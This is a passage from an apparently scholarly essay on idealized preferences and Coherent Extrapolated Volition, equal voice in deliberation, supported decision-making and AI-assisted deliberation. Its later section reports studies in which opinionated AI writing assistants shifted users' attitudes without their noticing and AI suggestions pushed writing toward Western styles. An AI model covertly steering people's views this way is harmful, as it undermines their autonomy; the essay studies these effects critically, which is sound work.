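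The comparison with chocolate is fair only if she has no other reason to listen to the adviser. If she wants to keep her friends and can't understand why they have stopped calling, the adviser has explained it, and she can use the explanation without sharing the feeling behind it. If she doesn't care about keeping them, Rosati's point is still right. Norlin remarks that whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted is an empirical question, but he doesn't pursue it.

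Ana might be more estranged than Carla from her adviser, the improved version of herself, even though Carla has more to learn. The missing capacities in Rosati's argument are emotional, and people who argue well do not always have them. Ana may never have had to notice how other people feel, so she might need a larger change than Carla to grasp what losing the valley would mean to those who live in it.

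Rosati imagines the actual person protesting that the fully informed one is "not really her", but Rosati's case does not rest on this protest. She grants that the adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, so long as the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a wider view. This is sensible, because people already take advice from others, such as doctors and friends. A defender of idealization therefore has to show that the improved self's standpoint addresses those concerns, rather than that she is the same person. An improved Carla who has stopped caring about rivers can still say whether the water will reach the village, but she is the wrong person to ask whether the river is worth fighting for.

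Rosati also doubts that we could trust what the process produces. She argues that becoming fully informed would change a person's character so much that it might introduce traits we would find repugnant. An adviser who had vividly taken in every cruelty in history might end up numb to cruelty. Murphy compares the complaint about authority to an older complaint against Rawls, that an agreement between imaginary people does not bind the real people they stand for.

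Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account against Rosati, who objected that it identifies a person with their current motives and so cannot help someone whose ideals conflict with those motives decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that the ideals are already among the motives. A coward who wishes he were brave has that wish now, alongside his fear, and a fully informed version of him can start from it. (Fred's hope of becoming someone who hates nobody works the same way in CEV.) Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information makes to a person's motives are beneficial.

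His first reply is good, but it helps only when the person has the ideal. The woman who criticizes her friends may not want to become more sensitive. The second reply depends on who judges the benefit. An improved self will probably approve of its own motives, but so would a self produced by a different education. If we judge by the actual person's ideals instead, the reply covers only the changes those ideals call for.

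### An adviser who has lived every life

Rosati also argues that the idea of a fully informed adviser, which the discussion so far has taken for granted, is incoherent. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy enough, because eating licorice doesn't change your tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only by already being a certain sort of person. In Norlin's summary, an adviser who could appreciate both would be such a chameleon that no independent personality would be left to prefer one.

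The defender of idealization therefore faces a dilemma, because an adviser who keeps Carla's character cannot enter into some lives, while one who can enter into every life retains nothing of Carla to do the choosing. Shemmer, who finds a similar argument in Sobel's work, thinks it succeeds against the usual full-information theory. Norlin is less convinced, and points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to awkward problems, not that one is impossible.

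Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. Suppose an adviser has to compare all the first kisses you might have. After the first few, the adviser can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone.

Perhaps the adviser doesn't need to live a life to assess it. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's LessWrong post about Sobel's earlier work, describes two such replies. Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let an adviser appreciate different points of view. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, argues that an adviser could assess a life flawlessly without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Novelists and biographers do something like this, so the idea isn't absurd. But an adviser who relies on descriptions of lives needs somebody to decide how to describe them.

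Velleman had already shown why that matters in his 1988 paper on Brandt. People can learn the same facts through statistics, a story or pictures, and their reactions may depend on which. So there may be no single answer to what someone would want if they knew all the facts. Suppose the dam will force forty families to move. Carla could learn this as a small percentage of the valley's population, or from a film of one family packing up its kitchen. Both are accurate, but showing her both doesn't settle what she would want, because her reaction may also depend on the order and on how long she spends on each.

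This result is awkward for CEV, which was supposed to stop articulate people from getting their way by putting things well. If improved wishes depend on how someone presents the facts, whoever designs the presentation has the same kind of influence over the improved Carla that a gifted speaker has over the actual one, and has it over everyone else at the same time.

### Sobel's objections and the parliament of selves

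In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how an adviser could acquire all the experience the theory requires. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out four objections from that paper, one of which they call "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so an idealized Carla at twenty may disagree with an idealized Carla at sixty, and it would take an argument to show that they will agree. Choosing one looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other.

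Two of the objections concern amnesia. Sobel holds that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The most plausible arrangement is therefore for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But suddenly remembering a life after hundreds of others have shaped the adviser's point of view may be very different from living it, so the adviser may misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. We could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but perhaps any version of Carla similar enough to represent her would go mad.

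The last objection is that the adviser might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Having known a far richer existence, it might regard Carla's life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage. That judgment would reflect the gap between the two lives more than how good Carla's life is. The danger is greatest for people who start with the least capacity. If improvement stopped at Ana's level, Ana's adviser would have about the same capacity as Ana, but Carla's adviser would have five times as much as Carla.

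Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that three of these objections fail against Bostrom's parliament of simulated selves. On their account, both amnesia objections fail because no member has to forget a life or recover the memory of hundreds of lives. The third fails because the members vote and trade, which gives them a definite way to combine differing views.

It is less clear that the combined view deserves any authority. One commenter asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people think a parliament of human beings can finally settle how to weigh one person's well-being against another's. Yudkowsky, also commenting on the essay, writes that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model. This is reasonable as engineering, since an AI needs some procedure it can run. But the members of the parliament may not be equally good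 at trading. A Carla who went to law school might get better terms than one who never left the valley, and then unequal voice would reappear among the versions of Carla.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also concede that if some lives can be judged only from the inside, no member can compare its life with all the others, and each may overrate or underrate parts of its own. They think this weakness might be fatal to a definition of a person's good but tolerable in a method of estimating it.

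Yudkowsky questions the assumption that living a life makes someone the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he does not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the lives he might lead by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire later. This seems right about heroin, but applying it to everything would reduce what an adviser can learn from experience, and that learning was the reason for adding all those lives.

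The parliament does not clearly answer the fourth objection, because members with splendid lives may still look down on ordinary ones. Yudkowsky suspects that the objection comes from a quirk of human judgment. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they currently stand, and a loss hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100 and Carla's is worth 5. To the adviser, Carla's life is a loss of 95, which hurts as much as a gain of about 190 to 240 would please. If the adviser also thinks of death as leaving nobody to suffer the loss, death may look preferable, even though a life worth 5, judged as an outcome rather than as a loss, is better than nothing.

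Experimenters can lead people who judge by gains and losses into circular preferences, so Yudkowsky thinks an AI extrapolating anyone's wishes would have to convert gains and losses into judgments about outcomes anyway. The extrapolated self would also have an accurate model of the actual person, so it could see that a modest improvement would delight her. Another commenter thinks an adviser who found Carla's life so poor would recommend raising her to the adviser's level, not killing her. That advice is kinder, but following it would change Carla herself, while CEV makes that change only in a model.

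Yudkowsky's reply answers the fourth objection, but it creates a problem in cases like Carla's. She loves the river as it is, and part of what she feels may be that losing something she has is worse than never having had it. If the AI removes every judgment that depends on a person's starting point, it may remove some of her opposition to the dam along with the quirk.

Gwern finds a more general weakness in the demand that the adviser never be wrong. If the adviser can sometimes err, it can also have incomplete information, and several of Sobel's problems disappear. Gwern adds that the objection would count against any moral system, since one can construct situations in which an agent following it might go wrong. A commenter on the post argues similarly that a good definition of "bald" doesn't have to classify every head, and that if some of your well-informed selves recommend one life and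 some another, perhaps neither life is better for you.

These are good answers if we treat the adviser as a source of evidence. They do less to answer another of Sobel's worries, quoted by Murphy, that the limitations the theory removes play a fundamental role in how we come to value things at all. People who can live only one life have to give up some things to pursue others, and much of what they call loyalty or commitment comes from doing so. An adviser who has lived every life may get every fact about the river right and still be unable to see why anyone would stay beside it.

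### Improving only part of a person

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, reaches the fully improved self gradually, through much the same series of corrections that Shemmer lists, but goes one step further. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so we correct for what he doesn't know. Another person would find stand-up comedy immensely rewarding if he weren't so shy, so we correct for his shyness.

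In the second example the theory is correcting character. A belief is correct if it is true, but there is no neutral standard of correct character. Noggle might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or a business degree if he became more worldly, and we can't say which change is the improvement without already knowing what makes a life go well. To avoid choosing, the observer has to take up the point of view of every person he could become. Noggle thinks philosophers arrive at this by treating well-being too much like truth. Someone seeking the truth can try to leave their own point of view behind, because what is true for one person is true for everyone. But a theory of well-being can't discard the point of view of the person it concerns, because what makes one person well off may do nothing for another.

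Noggle proposes to stop the corrections where they would destroy a person's integrity. By integrity he means the convictions, values and concerns that make someone the particular person they are, whether or not a philosopher would count the changed person as the same individual. He can imagine events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. The neo-Nazi might be physically continuous with him, but Noggle could not identify with the man and sees no reason why the man's desires should bear on Noggle's own well-being.

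The proposal relies on picturing the mind as a web. A few core desires and convictions are near the center, and a person's beliefs about means connect them to many other desires nearer the edge. Dave's wish for company is near the center. Whether he wants a cat depends on what he believes about cats, so correcting those beliefs brings his wishes closer to what he cares about most. Noggle would freely correct the edge and leave the center largely alone. Like Velleman, he thinks this also makes it possible to say what the person would want after the correction, because enough of them remains to determine it. Asking what he would want as a neo-Nazi is like asking what he would want after a lobotomy, without saying which parts of him would be left.

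If Carla has built her life around the river, Noggle's rule protects her love of it and still allows someone to correct her fear about the village. Most people would probably accept that result.

Rosati put a harder case to Noggle. A man whom Noggle calls Randy has organized his life around the novelist Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest and memorized *The Virtue of Selfishness*. His family find him rude and dogmatic, he can't keep friends, and he would very much like to be less isolated. Noggle answers that Randy has two core values that conflict. Randy can use his other values to decide between them, but he is then partly deciding who to be. Noggle compares this to choosing which game to play, rather than choosing a good move in chess. He admits that no sharp line separates the core from the periphery, so questions about what would benefit a person gradually turn into questions about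 what kind of person it is best to be.

A more serious problem is that a person's central convictions can be mistaken. A woman whose family has taught her since childhood that her wishes matter less than her brothers' may have arranged her whole life around that belief. Noggle's rule protects the belief because so much of her life depends on it. He accepts something like this consequence, since he thinks that even evil people might flourish by satisfying evil desires, and he treats which life is morally better as a separate question. His position is coherent as a theory of well-being, but it is much harder to accept as a rule for deciding which wishes an AI or a government should serve.

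Norlin sets the limit by what a person can learn, not by how central a desire is. He suggests asking what someone would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. He thinks Rosati might accept this, because she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and has the available information. The tactless woman's adviser would then have no more empathy than the woman herself could have. The adviser would not become a chameleon and would still be recognizably the same woman, but calmer and better informed.

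But this version restores the inequality that leveling was meant to remove. In the dam example, suppose that *k* is 1, Ana is already at her limit of 1.0, Ben could reach 0.8 and Carla 0.4. Ben's support rises to +0.4 and Carla's to −0.6. If the three then discuss the dam and each view counts in proportion to capacity, the group's support is (1.0 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 2.2, or about +0.31. That is almost the same as the result unequal voice gave before anybody learned anything. With equal weights the result is about +0.13, but then only the rule for counting votes makes the three equal, and Carla still knows far less than Ana about what she is voting on.

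A defender could reply that what Carla is "capable" of depends on how much time and teaching we imagine her having. She may be able to reach 0.4 by next month and 1.0 after ten years of good teaching, and it seems unfair to treat the results of poor schooling as her natural limit. But the longer the imagined education, the more it may change her. Norlin treats the difference between full and limited information as a detail, less important than whether a person's good is relative to their own point of view. That difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to give Carla an equal say without replacing her.

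### Why idealize at all?

Since any amount of improvement has a drawback, David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what justifies it for subjectivists, who hold that things are good for us because we desire them. As Sobel recounts the argument, Enoch compares idealizing someone's desires to making sure that a watch has a charged battery. Checking the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a run-down watch would be as good as any other.

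Subjectivists seem to be in a similar position. If desires make things good, it is hard to see why they would need improving. Improved desires could be more accurate only if there were already something for them to be accurate about. Enoch grants that idealized desires often give more plausible answers than actual ones, but he thinks that adjusting a theory until it gives the right answers is not enough to justify it. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly set out to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

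Sobel answers that a desire based on ignorance is not really for the thing as it is. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing how badly suited they are. She wants the marriage she imagines, but the actual one would make her unhappy. The purpose of information is to connect her desire with its object. Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the testers vary the order and have the person clear their palate between flavors. These steps make sense even if nobody knows in advance which flavor will win. The procedure shows the person what each option would be like, and their own reaction determines which they prefer.

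This is a convincing reason to correct Carla's belief about the flood, but not to make her kinder or better at mathematics, except where she needs these to understand what the dam would be like. It works best for ice cream, because trying the options doesn't change the taster's preferences, as Rosati's argument shows. Sobel says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't accurately forecast every option, and in his earlier paper he questioned whether any idealization could. He acknowledges that serious criticisms remain. Enoch was not persuaded, judging by the title of his response, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

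Some philosophers would rather appeal only to the desires people actually have. Dave already wants company and a cat would provide it, so perhaps we can explain why a cat would be good for him without mentioning what he would want if he knew more. Noggle thinks this only hides the problem. Suppose someone wants a minor political career, and he would get one if he converted to an extreme racist ideology and rose through the Ku Klux Klan. To avoid counting that as a benefit, these philosophers have to specify which changes in a person may count toward satisfying a desire, which is the same question that idealizing theories face.

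Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, summarizes a 2019 paper arguing that subjectivists need not say that the attitudes that matter are those you would have if you were fully informed or rational. Lin is not a subjectivist, partly because subjectivist theories seem to give implausible results about the well-being of newborn babies, but suspects that satisfying desires or achieving goals is one good among several. Dorsey holds that subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists have thought.

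The usual argument for idealizing is strongest where people have adapted to oppression. Someone who has learned to want very little can get everything she wants and still have a bad life. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace such preferences by appealing to ideal conditions. He thinks subjectivism can explain, without idealization, why her well-being should not be limited to satisfying these reduced wishes. If he is right, we can respect a person's actual attitudes without leaving her with whatever she has learned to settle for.

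Sobel's example of pineapple suggests how a theory might manage this. Someone who has never wanted pineapple may love it on the first bite. We can explain why it was good for her by counting her actual liking when she eats it, without an ideal adviser. But counting later attitudes brings back Sidgwick's difficulty. If the authorities build the dam and then send Carla to engineering school, her pride in the dam may be as real as anyone's love of pineapple. Lin raises a related difficulty about reasons for action: my later desires can depend on what I do now, so a theory that counts future desires has to specify which of my possible future desires matter. Even without an idealized Carla, we would still have to decide whether to count the desires of the Carla who would keep the river or those of the Carla who would be glad of the reservoir.

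## The case for changing the discussion and not the people

The group may only need to give the actual Carla a proper hearing, without an improved self to speak for her. Some remedies for unequal voice change the rules of a discussion, the ways of speaking it accepts and the help its members get. Nobody has to predict what she would want after ten years of hydrology. Her position on the dam starts at −0.8 and changes only if something in the discussion changes her mind. The remedies are meant to raise her weight from 0.2.

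Even if a better-run meeting raised Carla's weight only to 0.6, the same as Ben's, the group's position would fall from +0.31 to about +0.11 without anyone changing their mind.

### The speech that meetings reward

Deliberative democrats hold that a decision becomes legitimate through a public exchange of reasons, not through voting alone. Many of them expected argument to protect the weak, because a rich speaker's money and a professor's title should make no difference if only arguments count. In *Against Deliberation*, the political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) replied that supporters of deliberation cannot guarantee everyone an equal opportunity to take part. The philosopher Iris Marion Young (1997) made a similar argument. Scudder (2015) summarizes their shared complaint as being that allowing only rational argument favors people who already have power, including white men, and excludes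 people who rely on emotional speech or rhetoric.

Meetings tend to reward orderly, formal and calm speech. People practice speaking this way at universities and in professional jobs, which gives an advantage to those who have been there. Young thought that theorists of deliberation mistake calm for objectivity. An engineer can easily stay calm about a flood that will cost him nothing, and a man who shouts because it will put his house under water may still have his facts right.

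The norm also interacts with prejudice. Yamagishi (2022), explaining Young's argument, mentions the stereotype of the hysterical woman and the belief that immigrants demand rights while neglecting their duties. A woman who gets angry in front of people who hold the stereotype seems to confirm it, so she has a reason to say less. Deveaux (2016) reports that some Indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities object to having to translate their claims into impartial, universal reasons, which requires them, but not the majority, to give up their own way of arguing.

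In her later book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young called this internal exclusion. It happens when people are included in a discussion but the others do not take them seriously, whereas external exclusion keeps people out of the discussion entirely. The European Citizens' Panels had dealt with external exclusion by choosing participants at random, but some of Ballangé's participants still felt they had no right to speak.

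Young wanted discussions to accept greeting, rhetoric and narrative (which she first called storytelling) as well as argument. A greeting publicly acknowledges the people present as participants whom the others have to answer, before anyone has shown that they can argue well. Rhetoric includes emotional and figurative language and the ways a speaker addresses a particular audience on a particular occasion. Narrative lets people explain a need or a value that others don't share. In Young's example, wheelchair users who want a university to remove obstacles may have to describe a day on campus before anyone else understands what the obstacles are.

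*Elements of communicative democracy*, from the course wiki Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes Young as writing that these forms "supplement argument". They could not replace it. If Carla describes her family's year on the river, Ana learns what the dam would destroy, but not how high the water will rise. Ana still has something to learn from the story, even though her capacity in the dam example is 1.0. On Young's view, articulate people often don't know what a decision will do to others, and they find out only if those others can tell them in their own way.

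Sanders's alternative is testimony. People tell the group how they see things, and they don't have to present their view as a contribution to an agreement. That suits someone like Carla, who may have nothing to propose.

Accepting more forms of communication has drawbacks. Telling a moving story is also a skill, and some people have very little of it, so a meeting that rewarded stories might replace one privileged group of speakers with another. Demagogues also use rhetoric. Young admitted that people can manipulate an audience with stories and figures of speech, but she pointed out that they can do it with arguments too, and she relied on critical listeners to catch both. People would still differ in ability under her proposal, but their influence would no longer depend on a single skill.

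### Speaking time under different rules

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether a change in conditions changes people's voice, using 470 people in 94 groups of five. They recruited students and other residents at two sites in the United States and randomly assigned them to groups with zero to five women. A roll of dice determined whether each group would decide by majority or had to be unanimous.

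The participants knew that they would later earn money from a task, which turned out to be correcting spelling errors. Each group first had to choose the "most just" principle for redistributing its earnings. The options ranged from letting everyone keep what they earned to dividing everything equally. Members talked for about 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and voted in secret. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and calculated their share of the talking time. In a group of five, an equal share is 20 percent. These were the average shares in the mixed groups, in percent:

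| Women in the group | Each man, unanimity | Each woman, unanimity | Each man, majority rule | Each woman, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 17.9 | 21.8 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 22.2 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 24.0 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 28.9 | 17.8 | 18.3 | 20.4 |

Under majority rule, a woman alone among four men spoke for 13 percent of the time. When the group had to decide unanimously, a woman in the same position spoke for almost 18 percent of the time, and the remaining gap between her and the men could have been due to chance. Women also did well under majority rule when they made up four of the five members.

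Unanimity helped women only in some groups. Their share under that rule is nearly the same in every row, while men's share rises as the number of men falls. Karpowitz and colleagues explain that the rule makes every vote necessary and so encourages whoever is in the minority. Women in the minority used this to reach an equal share, but men in the minority used it to take more than an equal share. An organizer who wants equal speaking time therefore needs to know the group's gender mix before choosing the voting rule.

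Influence followed a similar pattern. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. When women were in the minority, a woman was named most often, alone or tied, in 25 percent of the unanimous-rule groups but only 13 percent of the majority-rule groups. Under majority rule, the only woman in a group was never named most often. Differences in speaking time accounted for about 59 percent of the conditions' effect on the gap in influence.

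Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that where women were few and the majority decided, women faced negative interruptions, and these women then lost influence in other people's eyes and in their own. Confidence therefore seems to depend partly on how the conversation has just gone, and not only on what a person brings to it.

The experiment is useful here because the researchers assigned participants to conditions at random. Different women took part in each condition, but on average they should have arrived with the same education, ability and confidence, and nobody trained them. The difference between 13 and 18 percent therefore came from the setting, as the reformers would predict. The researchers also checked whether women said less because they had different views on redistribution or because others had already expressed their views, and found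 that neither explained the gap.

The evidence is limited. Each condition contained only six to ten groups, all the participants were white and non-Hispanic, and the result for groups with three women under majority rule did not fit the researchers' prediction. The researchers also measured who seemed influential, while Kim measured whose side the group's opinion moved toward and found results little better than chance. A woman who speaks more may therefore earn more respect without getting her way more often.

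Changing the rule may also change people's views. Karpowitz and colleagues cite an earlier study of mock juries in which jurors shifted their opinions more when they had to be unanimous. They also acknowledge that unanimity can pressure a minority to go along in the end. Carla might speak for longer under that rule and then give in. So this approach starts from people as they are but can't guarantee that they will stay that way. Still, if Carla gives in, she has at least heard the others' reasons and could have held out. Neither is true when a computer model simulates an improved version of her and that version changes its mind.

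### How much ability equality requires

A better voting rule doesn't help someone who can't follow the engineer's report. In 1997, the political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson proposed that democracies should secure "equal opportunity of political influence." Under their definition, which Peter quotes in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, participation has to be voluntary and free of coercion so that nobody has an unfair advantage. Every citizen also needs the personal resources to participate effectively, so that nobody is at an unfair disadvantage.

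At about the same time, the philosopher James Bohman asked for "effective social freedom," which includes being able to take part in joint activities and achieve one's goals in them. Bohman, Knight and Johnson all drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who had argued that equal resources leave people unequal if some can do less with them. For example, Ana and Carla may each receive a copy of the report on the dam, but only Ana can use hers.

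Bohman was especially concerned about people whose silence others treat as consent. He wanted nobody to be systematically excluded, or to count as agreeing to a decision without having had a chance to dissent. He called it political poverty when people cannot take part effectively and the decision includes them anyway. The word "poverty" suggests a minimum. Once Carla can raise her objection and make the others respond to it, it may not matter much that Ana is still the better speaker.

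Knight and Johnson's standard seems harder to meet because it depends on how people compare with one another. If Carla learns to read the report and Ana hires a consultant, Carla is more able than before but perhaps has no more chance of influencing the result. Knight and Johnson were also more specific than Bohman about what people need. They listed basic cognitive abilities and skills, the effective use of cultural resources, and the capacity to form "authentic preferences." They concluded that political equality requires limits on social and economic inequality, partly because childhood poverty can reduce a person's intellectual abilities as an adult.

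By this point, the remedy acts on the people themselves. Teaching someone to read a technical report may change what they want, as the defenders of idealization know. The idea of "authentic preferences" is more troubling because somebody has to decide whether Carla's love of the river is authentic or whether she has merely learned to be content with the little she has. That decision could silence her more thoroughly than a rude chairman.

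Peter makes the related objection that the more abilities we require before a discussion counts as fair, the more contested questions we settle before it begins. If a particular school program is a condition of equal participation, minorities enter the discussion on terms set by the dominant group and will find it harder to argue that the program is culturally biased. But if we ask only for equal rights and basic resources, many people will still be unable to use them. Peter calls this the political egalitarian's dilemma. She sees reasons to favor the weaker requirement but concedes that it does not answer Sen.

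Peter also agrees with the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson that people should be able to debate the conditions of discussion themselves. This helps, but the people who most need better conditions will have to debate them under the current ones. It seems safest to begin with help that people can refuse and that doesn't require anyone to assess their values. A meeting can provide an interpreter, childcare, and someone who will explain the report for as long as Carla likes, and it can let her decide whether her preferences are authentic.

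### Support for people who cannot do it alone

Some people need much more than this. Liberal political philosophers usually expect citizens to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and people with severe cognitive disabilities may be unable to do so by themselves. The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, in *Thinking about the Good* (2009), argue that a trustee can help such a person put together an idea of the good that is still the person's own. They compare the trustee to a prosthesis, which does part of the work of a missing limb. A trustee can likewise do part of a person's thinking without substituting the trustee's own idea of a good life.

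In a hypothetical case, a man who does not speak is restless indoors and calm beside the river, but he pulls away whenever anyone leads him into the water. His trustee concludes that he likes being near water and dislikes swimming, arranges a weekly walk along the bank, and watches whether he goes willingly. The trustee has provided the generalization and the plan, but the likes and dislikes are the man's, and he can reject the plan by refusing to get out of the car. Nobody has asked what he would want if he were much more intelligent, which might be something different, such as chess.

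International law has moved in the same direction. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity includes the power to sign a contract or refuse an operation. States must give people the support they need to exercise it, with safeguards against undue influence and conflicts of interest. Lawyers call this supported decision-making, as opposed to substitute decision-making, in which a guardian decides for the person.

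In its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee that monitors the convention considered people whose wishes remain unclear even after significant efforts to find out. Courts and doctors had usually asked what was in such a person's best interests. The committee replaced that test with the "best interpretation of will and preferences." If a woman with advanced dementia can no longer say where she wants to live, her supporters should consider what she used to say, how she has lived, and how she reacts to each place now, rather than ask where a sensible person would live.

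Like CEV, this standard requires other people to infer what someone wants, but it uses different evidence. The woman's supporters interpret her life as it has been, without correcting it. If she has always preferred a cold house by the sea to a warm one in town, that counts in favor of the cold house.

The standard is harder to apply when a person's wishes conflict. In *The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2017), the psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes the will, a person's deeper and more lasting commitments, from the preferences they express at the moment. Someone in a severe mental crisis may refuse treatment that they asked for in advance while well. Following the will then means overruling what the person is saying now, which is a mild form of idealization, like setting aside Fred's hatred because he hopes to outgrow it. The evidence is better than in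 Fred's case because the person actually stated the earlier wish. Not all governments have accepted the committee's view. Canada and Australia declared that they understand the convention to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

### When the helper does the talking

The main objection to this support is that helpers may attribute their own ideas to the person they are helping, because a trustee, unlike an artificial leg, usually has opinions about what that person should do.

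The history of facilitated communication shows how badly this can go wrong. In this technique, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak while the person types. Families read fluent, intelligent messages and were understandably overjoyed. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues, in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), showed pictures to twelve autistic people and their helpers and asked the autistic people to type what they saw. When a helper and the person typing saw different pictures, none of the answers was correct, and some named the picture that only the helper had seen. The helpers sincerely believed that the words came from the other person.

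A helper's sincerity and affection are therefore not enough. The experiment also suggests a check, which is to vary what the helper knows or believes and see whether the message changes. Two trustees could work separately with the man by the river. If one reports that he loves the water and the other, a keen gardener, reports that he loves gardens, at least one of them is probably describing their own tastes. The man can also contradict a trustee by walking away, which makes the trustee's errors easier to discover than those of a helper who controls the keyboard.

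### AI as a mediator and a co-writer

AI can offer this kind of help to almost everyone. In the best-known experiment, *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks a winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it in response.

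The study involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The procedure is attractive for someone like Carla because nobody can interrupt her, and the system processes her three clumsy sentences as thoroughly as Ana's polished page.

Participants' own views also moved, and the groups ended up less divided than they began. That might be because people had finally understood each other, or because a fluent statement with the group's name on it is hard to disagree with, especially for people who doubt themselves. Young also objected that deliberative democracy, by aiming at agreement, can erase the differences that discussion was supposed to bring out. The researchers' analysis of the texts partly answers this objection. Successful statements respected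 the majority's position but also incorporated the dissenters' criticisms. Even so, the other members read a statement that took account of Carla's views instead of hearing from Carla herself.

A later project used similar tools outside the laboratory. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya et al., 2025) describes work with about 138 people in 2024, during the war in Gaza. The project produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, each supported by at least 84 percent of the participants on each side. This is impressive in wartime, but the participants already worked for peace, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with people who don't want an agreement.

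The results for writing help are more worrying, and they depend on the kind of help. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues had people with opposing views on gun control chat online, and an AI offered some of them more respectful ways to phrase messages they had already written. The conversations improved, but people's opinions about gun policy did not change. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant with a built-in opinion, which suggested the next words as people wrote, changed both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterward.

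*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this with two experiments and 2,582 participants. People's attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most did not notice that it was biased. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterward reduced the effect. The shift was larger than when people only read similar suggestions as a fixed text, so it seems to matter that people write the words as if they were their own.

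An assistant can change what people express without having a political opinion. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as their favorite food and festival. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. The assistant would suggest pizza or Christmas to someone who was about to describe something else. This is very close to Young's original complaint, because the software helped people write fluently but also led them to write like somebody else.

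A defender of support might answer that it still has an advantage over idealization, because Carla can read the result and cross out what she doesn't mean, which she can't do with the wishes of an idealized self. But the 2026 experiments weaken this answer, because someone who has written with a biased assistant may sincerely approve of a text she would have rejected an hour earlier. Her approval means more if she has first stated her view without help, in speech or any other form, and can compare the final text with it. Help that comes after she has stated her view, as in the gun control study, is less likely to replace that view than help that finishes her sentences.

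### What nobody in the room knows

Even perfect support can give Carla only what somebody already knows. If no engineer has studied how the dam will affect the groundwater, nobody can explain it to her, and a group in which everyone has an equal voice may approve a dam that ruins its wells. CEV has an advantage here, at least in theory, because its AI is supposed to have knowledge that no living person has.

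A discussion can sometimes produce knowledge that none of its members had at the start, as it did for Carmita Wood and the women she met with. Karpowitz and colleagues found that women talked longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups where most members were women, so separate meetings may encourage such conversations. But nobody can ensure that a discovery of this kind happens before a vote. A good helper at the unemployment office might have encouraged Wood to describe what the professor had done, but the clerk would still have had no category for it.

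## The view that differences in ability are part of who people are

Most reformers who change the rules of a meeting leave people's abilities roughly as they were for practical reasons. They would be pleased if Carla also learned to read an engineer's report, but slowing a discussion down is easier than educating everyone in it. Some disabled writers and philosophers have a stronger reason for leaving certain abilities alone. They hold that some differences in how people think and perceive are part of who those people are, so removing such a difference would replace the person, or at least destroy something that only that person could see.

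### Autism as a way of being

*Don't Mourn for Us* (Sinclair, 1993) addresses parents who grieve on learning that their child is autistic. Sinclair, who is autistic, tells them that no normal child is hidden behind the autism. Sinclair argues that autism affects every sensation, thought and emotion, so removing it would leave a different person. When parents pray for a cure, Sinclair writes, autistic people hear a wish that they would cease to exist and that "strangers you can love will move in behind our faces."

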